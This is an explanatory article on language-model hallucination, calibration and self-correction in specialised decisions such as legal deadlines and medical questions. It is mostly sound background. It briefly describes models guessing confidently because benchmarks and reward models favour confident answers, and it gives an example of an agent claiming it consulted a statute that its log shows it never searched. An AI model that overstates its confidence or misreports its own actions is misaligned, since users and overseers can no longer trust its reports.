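# Hallucination and error in language models making specialised decisions, and whether self-correction reduces them

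## What are hallucination, self-correction and an agent loop?

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that generate text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and lawyers, doctors and bank staff now consult these assistants when making decisions. Some of the answers are false, and a false answer can be as fluent and specific as a true one, with no sign of doubt. Researchers call such output hallucination. A common remedy is self-correction, in which the model reviews and revises its first answer. This usually happens inside an agent loop, a cycle in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again until it stops.

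People use all three terms loosely. "Self-correction", for example, has meant both a model rereading its own draft without any new information and a model being told by the experimenter whether its draft was right. Results from one case are a poor guide to the other.

### From training text to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software represents as numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its internal values so that it predicts the next token better. The result is a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model as learning the distribution of language in its training text, which means roughly how likely different strings of words are. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with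 more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, divides the methods into three types. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates sample answers. In preference tuning, a model trained to predict what people prefer scores the output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the output, for example by running a test or comparing the output with a fixed answer. Developers train a reasoning model to write out a long chain of thought before its final answer. Current products still go through both pretraining and post-training. Anthropic says its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, acquired language capabilities in pretraining and then underwent "substantial post-training" to become an effective assistant.

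The software turns the question into tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one, adds it to the text and repeats, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Sampling alone does not involve looking anything up. If a date in the answer is right, that is because training made it probable at that point in the text or because it was in the prompt, the text that the model receives.

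### A decision about one case

A domain-specific decision requires specialist knowledge, depends on the facts of a particular case, and harms someone if it is wrong. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives examples of such harm. An airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong refund information, and both the customer and the airline lost money. In legal work, models have produced quotations and citations from court cases that do not exist, and the people who relied on them faced professional consequences.

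In an invented case under an invented law, a homeowner discovers a crack in the foundation of her house on 14 May 2024. She files a claim against the builder on 2 June 2026, without a lawyer, and afterwards asks a law office to take over the case. The lawyers ask their language-model assistant whether she filed in time. For many years, owners had three years from the day they discovered damage to file a claim, but the legislature then cut the period to two years for damage discovered on or after 1 January 2024. Her deadline was therefore 14 May 2026, and she filed 19 days late.

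The question needs specialist knowledge (the current rule and the date from which it applies) and two facts from her file. An expert on limitation periods cannot answer it without the file, and the homeowner cannot answer it because she knows the dates but not the amendment. If an assistant wrongly answers "in time", she will pursue a lawsuit that the court will dismiss. In a similar case where the owner did file in time, a wrong answer of "late" would lead that owner to give up a sound claim.

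### Hallucination and other kinds of error

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is either false or unsupported by the sources the model was given. Researchers disagree about how broad the term should be, but most definitions include one or both of these criteria. Kalai and colleagues, who focus mainly on the first, write of "plausible falsehoods" and treat them as a special case of model errors.

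A model's answer can be true and still contradict the text it was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Whether that reply counts as a hallucination depends on whether the user wanted a summary of the passage or facts about the world. A clash with real-world fact is usually called a factuality hallucination, and a departure from the user's input or the documents in it is called a faithfulness hallucination. In the homeowner's case, if the assistant worked from a legal handbook printed before the amendment, the answer "The period is three years" would match the handbook but misstate the law. The correct answer, two years, would contradict the only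 source the assistant had.

Researchers also sort hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, including any document in it. An extrinsic one adds material that the prompt neither confirms nor refutes, so a reader has to check it against another source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's training data as that source, while Kalai and colleagues allow either the training data or external reality. If the assistant writes that the homeowner discovered the crack in May 2025, the hallucination is intrinsic because it contradicts her file. If it cites an appeal ruling that no court ever gave, the hallucination is extrinsic because her file can't show whether the ruling exists.

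The two pairs of terms overlap but are not equivalent. As Cossio notes, intrinsic hallucinations and failures of faithfulness both concern the given context, while extrinsic hallucinations and failures of factuality both concern knowledge outside it. But information from outside the context can be true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds a completion date for the manuscript that is not in the reference text. The date may well be accurate, but it is still an extrinsic hallucination under the older, source-based definition.

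Many wrong answers contain no hallucination. The assistant could get every fact right and still make a mistake in arithmetic or logic, or leave something out. Suppose the homeowner's file also holds a letter of apology from the builder, dated 1 July 2024, and the statute lets a late claimant ask the court for an extension.

| What the assistant writes | What is wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
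| The period is three years, so she had until 14 May 2027. | The rule is out of date. | Hallucination: false about the world |
| She discovered the crack in May 2025. | Her file has May 2024. | Hallucination: intrinsic |
| An appeal court extended the period for foundations. | No court gave such a ruling. | Hallucination: extrinsic |
| Two years from 14 May 2024 is 14 June 2026. | The sum is off by a month. | Wrong arithmetic |
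| The builder apologised on 1 July 2024, so the two years began again on that day. | The letter is real, but nothing in the statute gives it that effect. | Faulty inference |
| She filed 19 days late. (Nothing about an extension.) | Every word is true, and she never learns of her remaining option. | Omission |

Hospital studies often need the last category, omission. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of instructions for patients leaving hospital, defines omission as the absence of clinically important information that is in the reference text and is needed for safe care. It uses "hallucination" only for added clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor implies. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, sorts errors into omission, unsupported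 assertion and contradiction of the patient's record. Its contradiction category is close to intrinsic hallucination, and its unsupported assertion category is close to extrinsic hallucination in the source-based sense.

Hallucination overlaps with other kinds of error, since a wrong calculation also produces a false statement. Alansari and Luqman classify the answer "50" to 5 + 5 × 5 as a faithfulness hallucination, specifically a logical inconsistency. Kalai and colleagues count a wrong tally of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" as an intrinsic hallucination because the word is in the prompt. Identifying where an error arose still helps in choosing a fix. Looking up the statute corrects the error in the first row of the table but not the one in the fourth, where the assistant already has the right rule and needs a calendar.

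The tone of an error may matter more than its category to the person who relies on the answer. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives without any sign of doubt, whether it rests on an invented fact or a faulty inference. Five of the six rows would be confident errors if the assistant expressed no doubt. The omission is harder to classify because what the answer does say is correct. Calibration is the match between the confidence a model states or implies and the share of its answers that are right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Abstention is declining to answer, or replying "I don't know". An assistant that could not find the current statute might abstain, and the lawyers would then look it up themselves.

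### Once around the loop

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook, define agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. When the agent runs on a language model, it has two parts: the model, and a piece of ordinary code called the harness. The model only produces text. The harness assembles the prompt, carries out the searches or other actions that the model's text requests, and keeps track of what has happened so far. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reduces the idea to "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

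For the homeowner's claim, one run could go as follows.

1. The assistant reads the case. The harness puts the office's standing instructions, the lawyers' question and the homeowner's file into the prompt. The model picks out the two dates, 14 May 2024 and 2 June 2026.
2. It retrieves the law. The model produces a request for a search on limitation periods for building damage. The harness runs the search, which brings back a page from the outdated handbook, and appends that page to the prompt.
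3. It drafts an answer: the period is three years, the last day is 14 May 2027, the claim is in time.
4. It checks the draft. The harness asks the model to compare each statement in the draft with the statute now in force. The model requests another search, and this one returns the amendment.
5. It revises. With the amendment in the prompt, the model replaces three years with two, works out the new deadline and changes the answer to "19 days late".
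6. It stops, and the lawyers receive the revised answer.

Working products carry out steps 2 and 4 in the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness executes the model's request, adds the output to the existing prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another request. Developers often add a second stopping rule, such as a maximum number of rounds, and some agents pause to ask a person when they get stuck. None of these conditions depends on whether the answer is right, so if the model had skipped step 4, the loop would still have ended, with the answer "in time".

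Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) write the cycle as equations in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. At step t, the agent has a goal g and a belief state bₜ, its working picture of the situation. From these it forms a plan, pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g), and turns the plan into an action, aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ). The action changes the environment, the agent receives an observation oₜ₊₁, and it updates its memory and then its belief state to bₜ₊₁. After the first search in the homeowner's case, bₜ includes "three years", and each later plan is based on that figure until an observation replaces it.

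In an agent loop, a hallucination can also be an action. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". They distinguish this from a planning error, where the agent understands the page but picks the wrong action, and from a failure to follow instructions, where it understands the page but ignores the goal. A legal assistant makes the same kind of mistake when it reports that it has consulted the current statute but its log contains no such search.

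### Where the feedback comes from

Steps 4 and 5 are self-correction. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as using a model to refine a model's responses at the time of use, possibly with outside tools or knowledge. It describes three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response that uses the feedback. Some methods skip the written feedback and ask for a better answer straight away. Majority voting, where the software samples several answers to one question and takes the most frequent, doesn't meet the definition because no answer gets revised.

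The simplest source of feedback is the model itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They prompt the model for an answer, prompt it to review that answer, and then ask the original question again with the review attached. One of their review prompts is "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find." The model has only the question and its own output to work with. ("Intrinsic" here is unrelated to intrinsic hallucination.) In the law office, the assistant would reread its draft with the file and the old handbook page still in the prompt and nothing added. It might catch an arithmetic error, but it could deal with the amendment only by recalling it from training, if the training text contained it.

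External feedback brings in information from outside the model. The second search in step 4 and a lawyer's remark that the period changed in 2024 are both examples. For a programming task, it might be the error message from a failed test. Huang and colleagues also count comments from a different model. Often the feedback comes from a checker, meaning a program, model or person that accepts or rejects an answer. A date calculator could check the fourth row of the table, but it would accept the first row, because 14 May 2027 is three years after 14 May 2024.

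Oracle feedback is based on the known correct answer. Researchers can provide it in experiments because they test models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. In some studies the software also uses the key to decide when the model should revise. It compares each attempt with the key, stops if they match, and otherwise has the model try again. The law office has no key to the homeowner's case. If the lawyers already knew whether she filed in time, they would have no reason to ask, and Huang and colleagues make the same point about mathematical problems. A court will eventually settle the question, but long after the office has to decide whether to take her case. Kamoi and colleagues therefore class self-correction with answer keys as "unrealistic".

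An experimenter can also legitimately use the key to score answers before and after a revision, which gives two rates. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that the revision makes right, and the corruption rate, γ, is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Across many cases like the homeowner's, each change from a wrong "in time" to "late" raises c, and each change from a correct "late" to "in time" raises γ. If the experimenter also uses the key to select only wrong answers for revision, no right answer can change, so γ is zero by construction.

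## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

If the law office asked its assistant the homeowner's question ten times, seven answers might be "in time" and three "late", and all ten would sound equally certain. Kalai and colleagues saw something similar when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

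*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; preprint September 2025) gives a two-part explanation. Pretraining leads to false statements even when the training text contains none. Post-training could remove them, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward a guess over an "I don't know".

### Generating a text and judging one

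The first part rests on comparing producing a text with judging whether a given text is valid. A generator that never errs must in some sense separate valid texts from invalid ones, so generating without error is at least as hard as judging. Santosh Vempala, who presented the work of Kalai and colleagues in a December 2025 talk, said that "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate."

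To make this exact, the authors take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They assume that the training text contains only valid ones. For any base model, they then prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text drawn from the model is an error.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid texts and of errors.
- **err_iiv** is the model's rate of mistakes when it serves as a judge ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half of the test texts come from the training distribution, and the other half are random errors. The model accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it.
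- **δ** concerns the texts that the model accepts. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and the total probability they have in the training distribution.

Suppose the only texts are statements of 1,000 people's birthdays, with one true statement per person, all equally common. Ignoring leap days, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 possible false ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays. For the other 200 people it has learned only the names, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates.

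When used as a judge, this model accepts the 800 statements it has learned and rejects all others. True statements make up half of the test, and the model wrongly rejects a fifth of them, so err_iiv is 10%. The accepted statements have a total probability of 80% in both the model and the training distribution, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0 = 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of its statements concern the 200 people and only one in 365 of those statements has the right date.

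The proof treats the two kinds of wrong judgement separately. A false text that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| in the model but a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. A true text that the model rejects has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all such texts together have at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, even if they make up a large part of the training distribution. If δ is small, the model gives the texts it rejects roughly the same total probability as the training distribution does, and any of that probability that is not on true texts must be on false ones.

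Miscalibration can lower the bound on a model's error rate. Suppose the birthday model produced only the 800 statements it had learned. It would never be wrong, but it would give 100% of its probability to statements that make up 80% of the distribution. This makes δ 20%, which lowers the bound to just below zero. A model that always replied "I don't know" would also make no errors.

Pretraining discourages restricting the model's output in this way. The developer adjusts the model to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training distribution, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. Cross-entropy is large when the model gives a low probability to text that does occur. The model restricted to 800 statements gives the other 200 true statements zero probability, so its cross-entropy is infinite.

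Kalai and colleagues also give a more general argument that δ should be small after pretraining. It applies to any model flexible enough to multiply the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor s and then rescale all probabilities to total 1. At s = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to s has size δ, so a model with a large δ could lower its loss by changing s slightly. For example, if a model gives accepted texts 70% of its probability when they make up 80% of the distribution, the slope has size 0.1 and a slightly larger s lowers the loss. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since a model that gave every text the same probability would also have a δ of zero.

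### Facts that appear once

The bound is easier to use for arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts. A model can learn the rules of spelling from many examples, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. The result for such facts comes from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), and the later work extends it to models that answer prompts and can abstain.

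The singleton rate, sr, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. If ten examples mention one person's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. Abstentions in the data do not count as appearances.

The singleton rate is the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once. As the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains, this rate estimates the chance that the next item will be new. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday examples are singletons, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern someone whose birthday is missing from the training data. The expected errors fall mainly on those missing people, and the singletons only indicate how many of them there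 are.

For a base model, Kalai and colleagues conclude that a singleton rate of 20% should mean a hallucination rate of at least about 20% on birthdays. With N training examples and |E| wrong answers to each question, the full bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term can be large. For a million examples it is almost 12 percentage points, which would lower a calibrated model's guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to about 8%. For 100 million examples it is 1.5 points, which leaves the minimum at 18%. The paper also shows that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate.

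Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Models are more prone to errors on dates recorded in only one obituary and on many rare facts in professional fields. References to books and articles fit this pattern less well. Publications tend to be mentioned in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues reply that their theorem gives a minimum error rate and that other causes can push errors above it. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. This is consistent with the theorem, but it attributes one of the best-known forms of hallucination to a cause that the singleton rate does not measure.

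A model may also make errors because it is a poor fit for its task. A trigram model, which chooses each word from the two words before it, cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" if the pronoun that settles this came before those two words. If the two cases are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Current models have similar trouble counting letters because their input consists of tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, receives "DEEPSEEK" as pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts reliably by first writing the word out letter by letter.

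Language models also state falsehoods because their training text contains them. Outdated text can have a similar effect. The homeowner's assistant could say "three years" because decades of legal writing stated that rule, which was true at the time. The rule would appear many times in the training text, so its singleton rate would be zero.

### How the prediction has fared in tests

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tests how the hallucination rate changes with the singleton rate, the share of training records that appear only once. The researchers first used bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and any untrue record counted as a hallucination. As the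 researchers raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

A singleton rate of 20% on that line corresponds to a hallucination rate of about 10%, half the figure in the birthday example. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. But it means the singleton rate alone predicts the hallucination rate poorly. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied considerably with the type of model and the data, so they drew conclusions only about its direction.

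They then fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind current assistants, on 10,000 invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when the training data contained fewer singletons. The researchers also tried to raise miscalibration by repeating some training examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed near its earlier level, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. Whether miscalibration helps therefore depends on whether it moves probability towards statements the model has learned well.

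These are the most direct tests, and they support the direction of the prediction. But they used models far smaller than today's assistants, with artificial facts and fine-tuning instead of full pretraining. Kalai and Vempala were also the paper's two named reviewers.

*Innovation* (2026) looks at a simpler indicator, the share of generated statements that are absent from the training data. Across n-gram models, which extend bigram models to longer runs of words, this share closely tracked the hallucination rate, even though the experiment broke a core assumption of the Kalai–Vempala theory. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the language models used as judges were asked whether a text was a review, which is closer to a test of form than of truth.

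### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. To show that this is possible, they describe in their preprint a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is badly miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, and they expect the same of any post-trained model that has stopped hallucinating. In a talk on this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

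The database program avoids error by answering very little. For broad classes of formal languages, other theorists have shown that a model which generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid output or miss part of the valid range. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) adds that narrowing the range does not always reduce errors. In this theory, a language is a set of strings, and breadth is the density of an algorithm's output within that set. For any hallucination rate above zero and any density up to one half, the paper constructs a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate at exactly that rate and density. No algorithm can lower its error rate on that collection by covering less, or increase its coverage by making more errors. These specially constructed cases give no estimate for ordinary text, but they show that the problem is harder in some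 settings than the database example suggests.

The law office needs an assistant that answers the legal questions it can and abstains on the rest, since one that declined every question would be useless. The second half of the explanation is that developers have had little incentive to build such an assistant.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. A random guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that whatever a test-taker believes about the possible answers, at least one guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that can search the web still has this incentive to guess whenever the search finds nothing.

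Of ten influential benchmarks examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that may contain hallucinations.

Accuracy doesn't measure how often a model answers wrongly rather than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini and, in one condition, told both models that abstaining would earn nothing. GPT-5-mini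 had been behind because it declined to guess, and once it guessed on nearly everything, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, past o4-mini's 20.2%.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If q is the probability that an answer is right, its expected score is q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when q is greater than t.

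Suppose the law office's assistant has an answer that is 60% likely to be right, and the target is 0.75. The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Abstaining scores 0 and is the better choice. Under ordinary grading the same answer has an expected score of 0.6, so the assistant should give it. (The first version of the preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this target. That is a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile from 67%. The *Nature* version has 3.)

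| Confidence target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Several school examinations have already penalised wrong answers. The new elements are telling the model the penalty in advance and building it into the main benchmarks. If only a separate hallucination test penalised wrong answers, many accuracy scores would still reward guessing.

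In February 2026, the authors tried this with four leading models on SimpleQA. They compared each model's normal answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The right-hand columns below give the average score when the prompt included the rule and a wrong answer lost one point.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Same, with safeguard | Score, penalty of 1 stated | Same, with safeguard |
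|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score under the stated penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. This supports the claim about incentives, but the experiment changed how finished models were scored, not how they were trained. It therefore can't show how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmark pressure. A direct test would be to post-train two copies of one base model, one under each scoring rule.

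In the same trial, the models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but still too seldom. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so replying "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Stating the penalty for an error helps only as far as a model can estimate its own chance of being right. The authors also concede that real users rarely state a confidence target, and a lawyer asking about a deadline is unlikely to add one.

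### Signals of knowing and not knowing

There is evidence that models carry usable information about their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that used a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to the next token, to predict the accuracy of its answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a reason why pretraining would produce this information.

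Researchers measured confidence by sampling many answers to one question and grouping them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If 70% of the samples fall into the largest group, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. On this measure, base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (internal values that training adjusts) were well calibrated on question-answering tasks when they replied in a word or a sentence, meaning that their confidence closely matched how often they were right.

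The proposed mechanism resembles the argument about δ. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on certain questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its cross-entropy by shifting some probability away from its most probable answer whenever its confidence is 70%. To do so, it needs an internal estimate of that confidence before it produces the first word. This estimate concerns which answer the model is likely to give and need not include which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument in full and weaker versions of the other two, so for now the mechanism is a well-supported conjecture.

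The theory also suggests that calibration should fail when a model reasons at length before answering, because the model may have no easy way to predict its answer before it starts reasoning. In the experiments, chain-of-thought answers were less reliably calibrated, even from base models. Reinforcement learning from human preferences and similar post-training also broke the calibration.

If the law office's assistant is calibrated and answers "in time" in seven runs out of ten, that answer has a 70% chance of being right on questions of this kind. The lawyers normally see only one run, and if its answer is "in time", they can't tell from the wording that three runs in ten gave a different answer. A base model can therefore be well calibrated across many samples and still state each wrong answer confidently.

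### What post-training does to calibration

Measurements mostly show that post-training makes models worse at putting this uncertainty into words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It sorted the probabilities that each model gave to the answer options into ten bands, then measured the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of options that were correct. The weighted average of these gaps is the expected calibration error.

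Post-training raised the six models' average accuracy from 68% to 72%, but it also raised their average calibration error from 6 to 19 percentage points. Using the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, raised the average error further, to 22 points. Post-training alone increased the error by only about 2 points for the largest Llama model but by 32 points for the smallest Gemma model.

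This miscalibration differs from the kind that can prevent errors in the theorem. Expected calibration error compares confidence with correctness, whereas the theorem's δ compares the model's probabilities for whole texts with the training distribution. A model can have a large δ because it declines to give birthdays it has not learned, so a post-trained model that abstained at the right moments would have a large δ without having to be overconfident. But the six models in the study moved away from the base model's calibration and became overconfident.

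Benchmark scores may not be the only reason. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point to research on the reward models used in preference tuning, which often score confident replies higher whether or not they are correct. A model trained to earn those scores will learn to sound sure. This explanation bears more directly on the model's behaviour than benchmark rankings do, because reward scores are used to train the model, while the rankings compare finished models.

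The study also tested whether models judge an answer differently when it is presented as their own. The researchers placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 points when measured from the probability of the word "true", and by 27 points when the models chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high".

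## Why are specialised decisions more exposed to these errors?

Specialised decisions often depend on facts that few texts mention or rules that changed recently, whereas general-knowledge questions mostly concern facts that many texts repeat and that stay true for years. Specialised decisions also depend on details of the individual case, which no training text contains. A mistaken assumption in the question or a bad search result can cause further errors.

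### Rare facts

The less often a fact appears in training text, the more likely a base model is to get it wrong, which is the pattern behind the singleton rate. Finished assistants show the same pattern. When GPT-5 wrote at length about various subjects in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), its factuality scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for well-known subjects and from 0.50 to 0.63 for obscure ones.

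A model may fail on a rare fact because it never stored the fact or because it can't produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and had it supply the rest. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked about the fact in both directions, for example "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at that club?"

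Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. When it answered without a chain of thought, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. With one, its recall of the rare facts rose by 20 percentage points.

Models may make more errors on specialist rules than on facts from less-visited Wikipedia pages, since even those pages cover fairly prominent facts. Models also tend to mix up rare facts with more popular ones, according to earlier research cited in *RPDR* (2026). In the homeowner's case, the popular fact is the old three-year period, and the rare one is the amendment.

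Some of the measured decline in accuracy on obscure topics reflects how researchers grade statements they cannot check. For *LLMpedia* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles, moving step by step away from a starting topic. The share of statements that graders could confirm fell from 94% at the first step to 56% at the sixth, but the share they could show to be false stayed below 2%. The rest were unverifiable, so a lawyer couldn't rely on them either, but they weren't necessarily hallucinations.

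### Rules that change by date or place

A model has no stored knowledge of laws passed after its pretraining ended. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 115 questions about German provisions that had changed after the tested models' training ended. In one question, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of a lease. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January 2025. Without search, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions and gave fully correct reasoning on none. It never used the standard sentence that the prompt offered for declining to answer.

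The opposite error occurs when an older rule still governs a case. Suppose the homeowner's neighbour discovered a crack in December 2023. He has three years, even though the limit under the current statute is two. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested nine models in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), using Chinese civil judgments from the years after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. They scored how closely the provisions each model chose, including their versions, matched those the court had cited. Every model scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors, weighted by case, were citations of the new code where the older law applied.

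Rules also differ between places. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two models for three income limits in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The models had no search tools and little or no room to reason. On 25 of the 153 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol twice gave the same wrong figure, which was another state's current limit. For infants in New Mexico, for example, it gave New York's limit of 405% of the federal poverty level. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made this kind of error on 10 questions.

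Such a match can be a coincidence, because many states share the same figures, so Feng first checked whether the wrong answer was an earlier limit from the right state. Without the checks against a state's own figures, the counts would have been 47 and 37. On the limits for parents, which change every year, the most common repeated error for both models was giving an outdated figure.

Models may also make more errors about the law of smaller jurisdictions because less text exists about it. *Place Matters* (2025) found a lower rate of legal hallucination for Los Angeles than for Sydney, and suggests that this difference in available text partly explains the gap.

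### Questions unlike the training data

Practice questions for medical and legal exams follow familiar patterns, and a model can learn which answer usually goes with which pattern. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. The questions required the same medical reasoning as before, but accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B. Part of the drop may be because models rarely select this unusual option on any question.

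*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* avoids that problem by using clinical questions designed so that the habitual answer is wrong. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the four best models scored between 48% and 52%. Both experiments used models that are now well over a year old.

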